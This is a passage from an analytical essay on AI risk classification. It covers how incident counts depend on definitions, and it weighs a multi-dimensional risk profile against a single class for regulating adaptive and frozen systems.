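of the recorded incidents instead of half. Written rules probably suffer from a further bias, since a reporter may not think of a government formula as AI and nobody may submit the story to the database.

The count also depends on what people treat as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists as unresolved whether repeated occurrences of the same failure are one incident or many. Robodebt could count as one incident or as more than 400,000, one for each person affected. A fault in a frozen rule repeats in every copy of the system, while copies that revise themselves can each develop different faults. Counting each distinct fault once would therefore make self-revising systems look worse relative to frozen ones than counting every occurrence would.

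Researchers could not test INSYTE's profiles one by one, even with a much better database, because there are over a thousand times as many possible profiles as recorded incidents. They would have to test a few dimensions at a time. Two dimensions, underspecification and independence from intervention, have 36 combinations, so 188 incidents would provide about five for each.

### A profile or a single class

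Porter and colleagues argue that a single level makes it easy to play down risk, because people may treat a "Level 2" system as safe without looking at its other characteristics. Tesla's driver-assistance software supports their argument, because it stayed at Level 2 when a trained network replaced much of its code. A profile could have recorded that change. A profile also remains useful if one dimension turns out not to predict anything, since investigators can still use the others.

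A single class is easier to write into a rule than a profile. The FDA's distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms fits in a sentence, and a company can work out which kind it will be using before it builds anything. With a profile, someone has to decide which ratings trigger which duties. Porter and colleagues suggest that reaching certain thresholds might require a new certification. If the threshold for underspecification were 3, SCANNER 3 would need a new certification but SCANNER 2 would not, even though their descriptions are identical.

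They also suggest that regulators and insurers could calculate a global risk score from the profile. They do not propose a formula, but adding the ratings would lose most of the information in the profile. Two systems that need very different oversight could get nearly the same total. The junction software, which people have to monitor constantly, would score 29, and SCANNER 3, which inspects solar farms without real-time monitoring, would score 28.

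It seems better to use the full profile to design oversight and investigate accidents, and to base legal duties on a few facts from it that a company can document. One such fact is whether a system can change its own decision rules while in use without approval. A legal duty based on that fact would still cover very different systems, so a regulator would need the full profile to decide how much testing each one needs.
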